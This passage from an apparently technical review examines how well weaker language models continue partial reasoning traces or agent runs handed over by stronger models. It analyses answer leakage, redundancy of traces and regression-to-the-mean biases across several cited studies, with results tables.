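| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.76 | 43.60 | 53.24 | 63.80 | 68.06 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.28 | 36.16 | 38.50 | 41.98 | 60.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.76 | 42.18 | 46.26 | 50.06 | 60.80 |

Accuracy rises with every longer prefix, but no pair reaches the provider's own accuracy, a shortfall that Lu and colleagues emphasise. For a prefix curve, the comparison with the receiver's own baseline matters more. Given the first quarter of a trace, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4 percentage points below its unaided accuracy with one provider and 6 points below with the other. Differences that large would rarely arise by chance on 5,000 problems. Even with half of a trace from Llama-3.1-70B, it remained slightly below its baseline.

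One likely reason is that the experiment kept wrong traces. Gemma-3-4B failed on 32% of the problems and Llama-3.1-70B on 39%. A receiver that continues a wrong trace can fail a problem it would otherwise have solved. The unfamiliar style of the text may also contribute, as may the awkward prompt, which doesn't include an explanation that the text after the question is an unfinished solution.

The accuracies that Lu and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that belonging to the same family plays a "decisive role" in whether a handoff succeeds. At the 75% cut, the two same-family pairs closed 60% and 18% of the accuracy gap between receiver and provider, while the two cross-family pairs closed 79% and 23%. Prefixes from Gemma-3-4B helped both receivers more, at every cut, than prefixes from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama provider is more than seventeen times as large but was less accurate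 on these problems.

The paper's case rests partly on normalized relative gain, the change in accuracy divided by a baseline accuracy. The paper reports a gain of 0.37 when Gemma-3-1B continues a Gemma-3-4B trace from the first cut. The accuracies in the table give 0.15 if the baseline is Gemma-3-1B's accuracy and −0.39 if it is Gemma-3-4B's, so it is unclear what the published figure measures.

Gemma-3-1B's gains are also hard to interpret, because the model scored only 36.28% on MATH in Lu and colleagues' own setup, compared with the published accuracy of 48.0% that they quote. If their prompt or answer-extraction program put the model at a disadvantage, a prefix could have raised its score partly by showing it the expected format.

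They also scored the reasoning with a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. A solution's score is the average of its step scores, between 0 and 1. When Llama-3.1-8B continued Gemma-3-4B's reasoning, the score rose only from 0.839 to 0.870 between the first and last cut, while accuracy rose by 20 points. Averaging explains some of this difference, because a solution can fail on one step and still score well. For example, nine steps scored at 0.95 and one fatal error scored at 0.1 give an average of 0.865.

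### Agents that take over unfinished work

Many current systems run a model as an agent, which issues a command, reads the output and repeats this until it signals that the task is finished. An agent changes files as well as writing text, so a weaker model that takes over starts with the work already done and a record of it.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest equivalent of a prefix curve. They recorded complete runs by three strong models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and chose cuts between 15% and 90% of the way through each run. At each cut, they replayed the recorded commands to restore the files and let a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, work from there until it stopped. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, Qwen received the full earlier conversation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a log file of the earlier turns instead, which had given better results in most of their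 comparisons. The tasks came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks from open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Provider | Qwen alone | After 30% of the run | After 75% of the run | Provider alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | GLM-5.3 | 29.2% | 61.1% | 62.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSWE | Kimi K3 | 29.2% | 69.9% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| DeepSWE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2% | 56.6% | 67.3% | 68.1% |
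| Terminal-Bench | GLM-5.3 | 69.7% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Kimi K3 | 69.7% | 79.8% | 87.6% | 86.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.7% | 69.7% | 77.5% | 87.6% |

On DeepSWE, giving Qwen the first 30% of Kimi K3's run closed about nine tenths of the gap between the two models. With 45%, Qwen scored 72.6%, one task short of Kimi's own total. Small differences in this table mean little. In another set of runs at the same setting, GLM-5.3 alone scored 69.0% on DeepSWE, 8 points more than in the table, so its apparent tie with Qwen after 30% of the run may be luck. The rises of 27 to 41 points over Qwen's own score are far too large to be luck. On Terminal-Bench, a later handoff did not always produce a better result.

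Li and colleagues looked for the cause of these rises in tasks where Qwen failed from one cut and succeeded from the next. One task was to fit peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. At 30% of the run, GPT-5.6 Sol had inspected the data but not yet understood the horizontal axis, and Qwen, continuing from there, fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates. By 45%, GPT-5.6 Sol had tested and confirmed the conversion x = 10⁷/x_raw, and Qwen used it to finish the task. In another task, GLM-5.3's compression program was broken at both cuts, but by the second cut GLM-5.3 had traced the fault to a particular part of the encoder, and Qwen then rewrote the encoder successfully.

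Both cases resemble the insight in the 1989 problem, where one piece of information makes the rest manageable. But they are selected examples, and a receiver that succeeds half the time from either cut would fail at the first and succeed at the second on a quarter of all tasks, even if the reasoning between the cuts did not help.

On many of the other tasks, the jump probably occurred because the provider had already done most of the work. Li and colleagues trained a small model to detect when the provider has produced a substantial piece of work and run or tested it, with only local repairs remaining. On average, the model placed this point 27% to 41% of the way through a DeepSWE run and 56% to 69% of the way through a Terminal-Bench run, which fits the rise coming earlier on DeepSWE than on Terminal-Bench. A cut at 30% can therefore leave the receiver with a nearly complete program. In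 that case, the jump shows only that the receiver could not have written such a program itself, not which part it would have failed on.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the inherited files from that of the written record. The weaker model always kept the edited files, but it received either the full record of the run, a summary of it, or only a note that a previous agent had worked on the task. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. Claude Opus 4.7 handed over to Claude Haiku 4.5 in one pair of models, and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to GPT-5.6 Luna in the other.

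| What the weaker model received | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (weaker model alone) | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Edited files and full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The files already on disk account by themselves for more than half of each model's gain (6.3 of Haiku's 11 points and 11.8 of Luna's 17.4). The record added about 5 points for each model, and the 95% confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero. Ganz and colleagues did not test the record without the files, so it is unclear how much the reasoning would have helped by itself. Without the record, the weaker models also took 1.6 to 2 times as many further steps as with a summary written by the stronger model, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had already found.

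The record helps because of what it contains, since it lowers performance when the weaker model goes first. Opus scored 72.4% with Haiku's files alone and 69.2% with Haiku's files and record. Sol's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 79.7% when the experimenters removed Luna's record.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from conversations and simulated tool use, but it tests only one truncation point. Six models continued work that GPT-5 had begun. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 57.9% of tasks when given the full history and on 44.7% when given only the most recent part. Some of this loss comes from the benchmark's design, which keeps only tasks that depend on the earlier history. GPT-5.4 is also newer than GPT-5, so this pair is not an example of a weaker model taking over from a stronger one.

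Ganz and colleagues switched models after a set number of steps and counted only runs that were still in progress. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so later switches involve harder tasks, and this selection effect could make a plot of accuracy against switch time misleading. With the full record, Haiku's accuracy fell from 69.0% after early switches to 63.1% after later ones, but its unaided accuracy on the same tasks fell more, from 62.5% to 48.6%. The benefit of the handoff therefore grew from 6.5 to 14.5 percentage points. Li, Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting every run at a percentage of its final length.

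How much a prefix helps also depends on when the necessary information arrives. Ganz and colleagues tested handoffs on 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. Switching from Opus to Haiku recovered only 31% of the accuracy gap between them, compared with about half on the software issues. The last requirement always arrived after the switch, so Opus could not have done the decisive part of the task beforehand.

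## Forced answers compared with free continuation

The experiments in the previous section let the receiver keep working after the cut, while a forced answer allows no further written reasoning. Cheng and colleagues applied both answering rules to the same prefixes. Their results help show whether a jump in a prefix curve marks a step the receiver could not do, or only the place where the provider wrote down the answer.

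### Two answering rules for the same prefixes

The table gives the accuracy of the three providers and four receivers when each reasons by itself.

| Role | Model | AIME 2024–2026 | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 84.44% | 81.22% | 96.04% |
| Provider | Qwen3-4B | 70.00% | 75.61% | 90.21% |
| Provider | gpt-oss-20b | 76.67% | 83.17% | 79.58% |
| Receiver | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.56% | 63.17% | 61.88% |
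| Receiver | Qwen3-0.6B | 15.56% | 40.73% | 8.12% |
| Receiver | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.67% | 61.95% | 24.58% |
| Receiver | SmolLM3-3B | 40.00% | 63.41% | 10.21% |

The benchmarks differ in how easily a receiver can guess correctly. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never right. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and test knowledge the receiver may already have. A ZebraLogic puzzle gives clues about who lives in which house and what attributes they have, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell of the grid is right.

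Accuracy generally rises with prefix length for both forced answers and free continuation. On AIME and ZebraLogic, forced answers stay poor until late in the trace, while free continuation often does better from the same partial prefixes. On MMLU-Pro, free continuation is already strong with no prefix.

### What complete traces transfer

With the longest prefixes, the receivers nearly match their providers. Averaged over all pairs and both rules, the gap is 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Some of the ZebraLogic errors seem to be badly formatted answers. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) likewise found that one model's reasoning often leads other models to the same answer.

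*Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?* (Khalafyan, 2025) has the most complete set of pairings. It tested five sizes of Qwen3 on the 448 four-option science questions of GPQA-main. Each model wrote a full trace for every question. Each model then read every trace, including its own, and answered each time with only a letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Provider | Receiver 0.6B | Receiver 1.7B | Receiver 4B | Receiver 8B | Receiver 14B |
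|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14.06 | 16.52 | 19.64 | 19.87 | 20.54 |
| 1.7B | 22.10 | 27.23 | 29.46 | 32.37 | 33.71 |
| 4B | 34.15 | 34.60 | 40.85 | 41.07 | 41.96 |
| 8B | 42.19 | 43.08 | 43.97 | 46.65 | 51.79 |
| 14B | 54.24 | 54.69 | 55.58 | 58.71 | 59.15 |

Replacing the smallest provider with the largest raises accuracy by 36 to 40 points, whichever model answers. Replacing the smallest receiver with the largest adds only 5 to 12. With the 14B model's traces, the 0.6B model comes within 5 points of the 14B model itself. (The paper puts the uncertainty of these figures at about 0.06 points, but with 448 questions the standard error of a score near 54% is about 2.4 points.)

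The top row calls for more caution because all five scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing, so many of the outputs were probably not valid answers. Khalafyan had the models always choose the most probable next token, which can make a small model repeat itself, and the 0.6B model's traces averaged 14,566 tokens, compared with 4,639 for the 14B model's. The software also truncated inputs that were too long. The 14B model's score of 20.54% with the smallest model's traces is therefore poor evidence that bad reasoning misleads a good receiver.

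The bottom row is easier to explain, because a finished trace usually states its conclusion and the 0.6B receiver can copy it without learning graduate-level science. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, found a similar pattern with Jev, a model that scores a fixed list of options without writing any text. When Jev saw each question and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of a completed trace, it chose the same option as the provider 99.1% of the time. Copying would be enough to produce that agreement, but Jev could also have reached many of the answers by itself.

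### When the answer appears in the prefix

To test for copying, Cheng and colleagues found the first prefix of each trace that contained the correct answer. On AIME, a program searched for the correct integer as a separate number anywhere in the text. On the other two benchmarks, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, searched for an explicit statement of the complete answer. Its labels matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked. They then found the first prefix from which each receiver answered correctly, counting only runs where the provider was right and the receiver was right at least once.

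| Benchmark | First correct forced answer comes before leakage | First correct free continuation comes before leakage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of first correct forced answers come at or after the point where the answer first appears in the trace. In one example, the answer first appears 70% of the way through Qwen3-4B's trace. No receiver gives a correct forced answer before that point, and several switch to the correct answer at the same cut. When the same receivers can continue reasoning, some succeed from earlier cuts, which differ between receivers.

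Comparing receivers supports the same explanation. With Qwen3-4B as the provider, the forced-answer curves of all four receivers almost coincide on AIME, although their unaided accuracies differ widely. The curves therefore follow the provider's text rather than each receiver's ability. A jump in a curve shows when the provider reached its answer, but very little about the receiver.

The program's test for leakage on AIME is crude. An answer such as 25 may appear early as an intermediate result or a number in the question, which makes the program record leakage too soon. This inflates the 94.5% and makes the 88.11% an underestimate. The program can also record leakage too late when a problem asks for m + n, where m/n is the quantity the solver has to find. Once the prefix contains the fraction, only the addition is left to do, but the program does not yet count the answer as leaked.

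The definition of leakage matters for ZebraLogic because the judging model recorded it only when one continuous statement gave the whole grid. A trace could therefore establish every cell separately without counting as leaked. When Cheng and colleagues counted individual cells, an average of 82.8% had appeared by the first correct forced answer. That may leave almost nothing to solve, because in a puzzle with five houses, four stated values of an attribute determine the fifth, so 80% of the cells can determine the whole grid without any of the clues. Under free continuation, the receivers had seen only 37.7% of the cells at their first success, so they still had substantial work to do.

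The MMLU-Pro result has another cause. The receivers' forced-answer curves differ even with no prefix and keep roughly the same order until they converge near the end. A receiver that has learned the relevant fact can answer without the prefix, so early correct answers on this benchmark often come from the receiver's own training.

### The problem with counting first successes

Both AIME percentages depend on the earliest success among many attempts. The receiver answers from ten prefixes, which gives it many chances to be right by luck. The measure favours early cuts because one lucky answer at an early cut determines the result, even if the receiver fails at the next cut.

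The bias can be large on multiple-choice questions. A receiver that guesses at random among ten options, independently at each of six cuts, is right at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Real answers at neighbouring cuts are not independent, so the true rate from guessing is probably lower, but some of the 64.4% on MMLU-Pro must come from luck. Luck barely affects forced answers on AIME, because a random guess at a number up to 999 is very unlikely to be right.

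Free continuation on AIME is prone to early successes by chance. Suppose a receiver solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, with or without a prefix. A majority vote of five attempts is then right 16% of the time, as in the earlier example. Over six cuts before leakage, the chance of at least one correct vote is 1 − 0.84⁶, or about 65%. That vote would be counted as an early success even though the prefix had no effect.

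The count of first successes also appears to include problems that the receiver can solve alone. On AIME, unaided accuracy averages 34% for the receivers and 77% for the providers. If the providers solve nearly everything the receivers do, about 45% of the counted runs are on problems the receiver can solve without help. The 88.11% figure therefore shows that receivers continuing freely rarely need the answer to appear in the prefix before they succeed, but much of that success cannot be credited to the prefix.

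A fairer count would compare each receiver's results with a prefix to its results from the same number of attempts without one. Wang, Xue and colleagues came closer to this by asking every receiver to answer from the question alone. They collected traces from seven providers on five multiple-choice benchmarks and tested three receivers: Jev and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one that picks an option directly and one that writes a short answer. The receivers saw only the last 1,000 or so tokens before each cut, so for long traces they saw a moving window rather than the full prefix.

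Before seeing any reasoning, all three receivers were right in 44% of the 15,030 cases and all three were wrong in another 23%. The table shows how the version of Luna that writes an answer performed in these two groups. The values in the second column follow from the group definitions.

| Group | Question alone | 10% cut | 50% cut | Complete trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three receivers initially wrong (3,455 cases) | 0% | 14.5% | 25.5% | 33.7% |
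| All three receivers initially right (6,597 cases) | 100% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

An ordinary prefix curve combines these groups. Most of the accuracy it shows comes from questions the receivers could already answer. On the questions that could reveal missing knowledge, accuracy rises slowly, and the receivers are still wrong two thirds of the time after seeing the complete trace. The providers presumably get many of these questions wrong too. Even the early rise from 0% to 14.5% may be partly due to luck, because a receiver that failed once might have succeeded on a second try with the question alone.

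A prefix can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, which an average gain does not show. With the 10% cut, 10.2% of all Luna's answers changed from wrong to right and 7.4% changed from right to wrong, for a net gain of 2.8 points. The position of the useful text in the trace also varies by benchmark. For Jev, the 10% cut raised accuracy by 8.6 points on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical questions. On GPQA Diamond, the same cut lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while the complete trace raised it by 10.9.

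### What helps before the answer appears

Part of the study by Cheng and colleagues excludes problems that the receiver solved without a prefix. They kept only AIME cases in which the receiver failed alone but succeeded by free continuation from a prefix that did not yet contain the answer, which left 494 prefixes. The unaided accuracies imply that the receiver failed alone in roughly 700 combinations of provider, receiver and problem, so it succeeded from at least one such prefix in around 70% of them.

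DeepSeek-V4-Flash sorted the 494 prefixes by what they contain:

- 235 (47.57%) supply an approach, such as a useful representation or a division into cases.
- 234 (47.37%) supply concrete intermediate results.
- 25 (5.06%) are mixed or unclear.

In one prefix of the first kind, gpt-oss-20b analyses a game in which players take 1 or 4 tokens from a pile. It defines a losing position as one from which every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. The receiver, the distilled Llama model, still has to work through small piles, find that the pattern repeats every five tokens, and count.

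A prefix with intermediate results comes from a problem about non-negative integers with a + b + c = 300. By the cut, gpt-oss-20b has reduced a second condition to

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

The prefix omits the decisive step, though it looks like most of the work. That step is to see that the two conditions together are equivalent to (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100, which makes the counting easy. The same Llama model failed without the prefix and succeeded with it, so it apparently found this factorisation, or some other way to finish, by itself. The label "intermediate results" describes what the prefix contained but doesn't identify what the model had been unable to do without it.

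One of the successes in the examples may have been luck. Its prefix, one of those the judge could not classify, does little more than note that the problem involves numbers in base b and consider which digits are allowed. This seems unlikely to have supplied a missing ability. The receiver could probably already solve the problem sometimes and happened to do so at this cut. One failed vote without a prefix does not rule this out.

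The even split between approaches and results is uncertain too. The authors read 50 of the labels and agreed with 42. If the same 16% error rate applied to all 494 labels, and every error favored the same category, the true split could be as uneven as 64% to 31%. Longer prefixes are also more likely to contain intermediate results, whether or not the receiver needs them. To show that the content made the difference, an experimenter would need to compare each prefix with other text of the same length.

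### Stopping when the receivers agree

Cheng and colleagues also simulated a practical use of these curves on the stored traces. If several cheap receivers give the same answer from a partial trace, an operator could stop the expensive provider there without knowing the correct answer.

Stopping at the first agreement is risky. When four receivers gave forced answers on AIME, this rule used 68% of the provider's reasoning and scored 11.93 points below the provider. Requiring the same agreed answer at two successive cuts used 82% and scored 1.51 points above the provider. The stricter rule works largely because it usually stops after the answer has leaked, which was true of 91.67% of its stops, compared with 66.89% for the simpler rule. With free continuation, the stricter rule used 74% of the reasoning and scored 0.74 points below the provider, but the 74% excludes the tokens that the receivers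 write.

Some of the reported savings on MMLU-Pro cannot be right. The stricter rule can never stop before the simpler one, yet with two receivers and free continuation it reportedly used 41% of the provider's reasoning, while the simpler rule used 57%.

### How much of a finished trace is redundant

If the answer appears well before the end of a trace, the text after it should add little. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters* with eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every place where a trace reaches a candidate answer, right or wrong. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they checked.

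Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged. The first candidate came later on AIME than on the easier MATH-500, so where leakage occurs depends on problem difficulty as well as the provider.

Bachmann and colleagues earlier found that a fifth of a trace already helps a weak model on AIME. If the first candidate answer usually appears in the second half of a trace, leakage is unlikely to explain most of that gain, although these figures are averages and some answers may appear very early.

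Kang and colleagues also cut traces off at a candidate answer and had the same model write its final response. They used only traces that ended correctly and reached the correct answer more than six times. The response differed from the candidate in fewer than 0.5% of these traces, so a forced answer reliably repeats an answer already in the text.

#### Measuring the shortest sufficient prefix

Other researchers measured redundancy by forcing a model to answer from its own truncated trace. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. Of the problems the model had solved with its full reasoning, it still solved over 90% with the first three quarters of that reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter.

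Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, report even more redundancy. They divided 1,880 correct traces from four models into steps, found for each the shortest prefix after which the model answered correctly when forced to answer, and counted the rest of the trace as redundant. The average redundant share ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark (MATH-500 and the grade-school problems of GSM8K). In six of the eight, the median trace needed only its first step.

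This measure again records the earliest success among up to 30 tests per trace, and a later prefix may give a wrong answer without affecting the score. The shortest prefix tested contains one step, so the measure cannot show whether that step helped or the model could have solved the problem with no written reasoning. One of the paper's examples is an 86-step trace for a problem about where the function log x² is defined. The first step is enough for a correct answer, but a capable model might well have answered correctly from the question alone.

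Han and colleagues tested one of the same models as Zhai and colleagues on the same benchmark, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of the bias. Zhai and colleagues found that at least half of the model's correct traces had produced a correct forced answer somewhere in their first fifth. Han and colleagues scored each cut separately and found slightly less than half correct at the end of the first quarter. The difference is in the expected direction, though the two studies divide traces differently and use different samples of problems.

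Redundancy also depends on which model reads the trace. When GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, answered from the same prefixes, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%. A provider's ability to answer early from its own trace is therefore weak evidence of how much of that trace a weaker model would need.

Reasoning traces are less redundant on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH-500, redundancy dropped from 73% to 46% for the distilled 7B model and from 94% to 83% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. One number-theory trace had no redundancy because each of its 45 steps contributed to a base conversion.

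Zhai and colleagues then compared the first part of a trace with equally long pieces from the end, the middle and random positions, using 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the trace was enough for 100% accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, pieces from the end gave at least 96%. Pieces from the start had to cover half the trace to reach 75% to 85%, and the middle and random pieces fell in between. The end helps most because it states the answer, often several times. An experimenter who measured only forced-answer accuracy would therefore conclude that the important reasoning happens last.

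#### Half a trace in programming tasks

Programs are harder to guess than multiple-choice options or short numbers. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) cut stored traces from four reasoning models and had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, write the program from what remained. They mainly compared these programs with ones Qwen3-32B wrote from the full traces, so that the effect of the cut isn't confused with the effect of having a different model write the answer.

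Keeping half of each trace produced no statistically significant loss. The largest drop was from 79.3% to 76.2%, for QwQ-32B's traces on HumanEval Pro, a set of 164 tasks in which a program must reuse the solution to a simpler problem. But the test had little power to detect a drop of this size, which amounts to five tasks. Huang and colleagues corrected for 180 comparisons, so their smallest p-value had to be below about 0.0003 to count as significant.

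They also measured how well Qwen3-32B does with no trace, which allows an approximate prefix curve. The table averages their results over the four providers. The no-trace figures come from separate runs.

| Benchmark | No trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 66.9% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 68.3% |

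On HumanEval Pro, the full trace adds 7 points, and the first half supplies about three quarters of that gain. On MBPP Pro, a similar set of 374 tasks, the full trace added almost nothing for this receiver, so half of it can be removed with little loss. If the shortened traces are compared only with the full trace, the reasoning seems redundant on both benchmarks, and only the score with no trace shows the difference between them. The study also covers bug fixing in real projects, but no condition there scored above 8.7%, which is too low to show the effect of the cuts.

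In programming tasks, a reasoning trace can also leak the answer, since it may contain a complete draft of the program. Huang and colleagues cut traces shortly after the first function that could serve as the solution. This removed 31% to 46% of the text on the two code-generation benchmarks and changed accuracy by −3.0 to +1.3 points. The first draft was evidently good enough in most cases, but later revisions still helped for some providers.

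## Problems the weaker model cannot solve alone

Most prefix curves include many problems that the receiver can already solve, so they show little about the abilities it lacks. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) tested receivers only on problems that the receivers rarely or never solve alone. They define guidability as a receiver's success rate on these problems when it is given part of a stronger model's trace. Guidability was low in mathematics, which seems to contradict Bachmann and colleagues' claim that 20% of a trace can let a weaker model solve problems it otherwise could not.

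### How the guidability test works

Li and Goyal first had each receiver attempt 1,507 mathematics questions eight times, and kept the questions it solved at most once. They then cut traces from three stronger providers (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B) at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of their tokens, placed each prefix at the start of the receiver's reasoning field, and let the receiver continue from there. They left out the receiver's own earlier reasoning because a mistake in it might have misled the receiver regardless of the provider's prefix.

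The test requires a model to fail enough questions on its own. Five of the fifteen models in the study solved nearly all the questions, so the mathematics results cover only the other ten, which have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

Each receiver has an individual set of problems that it nearly always fails. Weaker receivers have larger and easier individual sets. The set for R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had 363 problems with a QwQ-32B trace, while the set for the 32B model of the same series had 162. A shared set contains only the problems that all ten receivers nearly always fail, so that the receivers can be compared on the same problems.

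### Results on mathematics

The table gives the mean success rate of the ten receivers at each cut, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Share of trace given | Success, individual sets | Prefixes containing the answer, individual sets | Success, shared set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% (10.8–20.8) | 6.1% | 2.9% (0.9–5.2) |
| 40% | 22.6% (16.2–30.6) | 12.5% | 4.6% (0.9–9.0) |
| 60% | 30.4% (22.0–40.0) | 22.0% | 7.6% (4.1–11.0) |
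| 80% | 38.9% (28.7–49.7) | 33.3% | 10.4% (5.8–14.2) |

No receiver averaged above 9.2% on the shared set or 35.0% on its individual set across the four cuts. Every percentage for the shared set matches a whole number of successes out of 345, so each cut probably had 345 prefixes, each attempted once. If so, the lowest score in the table, 0.9%, represents three successes.

Li and Goyal conclude that all the models fail to use guidance effectively on problems beyond their own capabilities, citing the shared-set figure. But the shared set is a severe test for a small model, because it contains only problems that the 32B receivers also fail to solve. R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 3.0% there and 28.4% on its individual set. Only the individual set can measure whether a prefix helps a 1.5B model solve problems that a 32B model solves alone.

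Receivers did not consistently do best with prefixes from the model they were trained to imitate. Qwen3-1.7B, which learned partly from Qwen3-235B, scored 25.6% with that model's prefixes, 31.1% with QwQ-32B's and 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1's. The two OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B but also did best with DeepSeek-R1's prefixes. Three of the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did best with their own teacher's prefixes, but their advantage was no larger than that of Qwen3-1.7B and the OpenThinker3 models. The comparison is rough because each provider's traces cover a different selection of problems.

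### Prefixes that already contain the answer

Some of the successes may have required no further reasoning, because on average 18.6% of the prefixes for the individual sets already contained the correct answer. Li and Goyal subtract this share from each receiver's score, which leaves an average of 8.1 percentage points. This remainder is not the success rate without leakage.

Let L be the share of prefixes that contain the answer, a the receiver's success rate on those prefixes, and b its success rate on the rest. The overall score S is

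S = La + (1 − L)b,

and subtracting L gives

S − L = (1 − L)b − L(1 − a).

The rate without leakage is b. Even if the receiver always accepted a stated answer (a = 1), the difference would be (1 − L)b, which is smaller than b. With the average figures, b would then be (26.7 − 18.6)/81.4, or about 10%. If the receiver accepted the stated answer only 80% of the time, b would be (26.7 − 0.8 × 18.6)/81.4, or about 14.5%.

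A weaker model's accuracy can even be lower than the share of its prefixes that contain the answer. At the 80% cut, R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 43.0%, although 46.2% of its prefixes contained the answer. It must have failed on at least 7% of the prefixes that contained the answer, which fits Li and Goyal's observation that receivers sometimes reject a correct answer and switch to a wrong path.

At the 20% cut, so few prefixes contain the answer that the value of a makes little difference, and b must average between about 9% and 16%. Most successes at this cut therefore came from prefixes that did not state the answer.

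The later cuts are much harder to interpret. If receivers kept a stated answer 97% of the time and solved 10% of the remaining cases at every prefix length, their mean scores at the four cuts would be 15.3, 20.9, 29.1 and 38.9%, all within two points of the actual scores. The entire rise with prefix length could therefore come from leaked answers. Receivers may also reject stated answers more often and gain more from the reasoning. Separate success rates for prefixes with and without the answer would help distinguish these explanations, but they would need to be compared problem by problem, because a trace that has not reached its answer by the 80% cut probably belongs to a harder problem.

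Searching prefixes for the answer also misses those that give away the rest of the solution without stating it. Zhou and Li cut a model's own successful Countdown reasoning just before and just after the first arithmetic operator of its answer. Late in training, the model completed the solution 61.7% of the time from the first cut and 99.9% from the second.

### Results on programming

Scores were higher on programming questions. Li and Goyal applied the same selection rule to 1,762 of them, with seven receivers. Success rates averaged over cuts ranged from 20.9% to 47.3% on the shared set and from 36.2% to 56.4% on the individual sets.

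To find out how much of this came from the prefix alone, they also forced the receivers to answer immediately after it. They report that at longer prefixes, forced answers did at least as well as free continuation for most models, and conclude that the models cannot genuinely continue the reasoning. Their figures do not support this, because forced answers did at least as well for only three of the seven receivers at the 80% cut and for none at the 60% cut. Two of those three, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, are further-trained versions of the third, R1-Qwen-1.5B. The table averages the individual-set results separately for these three and for the other four receivers.

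| Share of trace given | R1-Qwen-1.5B and its two descendants: free | The same: forced | Other four receivers: free | The same: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 16.2% | 27.7% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 30.6% | 28.1% | 46.4% | 30.9% |
| 60% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 61.9% | 52.1% |
| 80% | 58.9% | 62.3% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

The R1-Qwen-1.5B group gains almost nothing from further reasoning. The other four receivers gain about 12 points at the 20% cut and 15 at the 40% cut, so they seem to build on the prefix. The gain shrinks at later cuts, as expected if the prefix more often contains the whole solution.

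A correct forced answer does not prove that the prefix contained the solution, because the receiver may be able to write a short program from a plan alone. The study also reports no forced-answer baseline without a prefix.

### Problems the receiver failed by chance

Selecting problems by past failure also lets in some that the receiver can sometimes solve. If a receiver solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, it has about a 50% chance of solving it at most once in eight attempts. The problem then enters the test as one the receiver cannot solve, although a new attempt has a 20% chance of success. This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result that is partly due to luck usually give a less extreme result the next time.

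For example, suppose a receiver never solves any of 100 problems and solves each of another 100 on 20% of attempts. The selection rule keeps all of the first group and about 50 of the second. The receiver solved these 150 problems on only 2.8% of its attempts during selection, but would solve them on 6.7% if it tried again with no prefix. Its success rate would therefore more than double even if the experimenter gave it a useless prefix in the second round.

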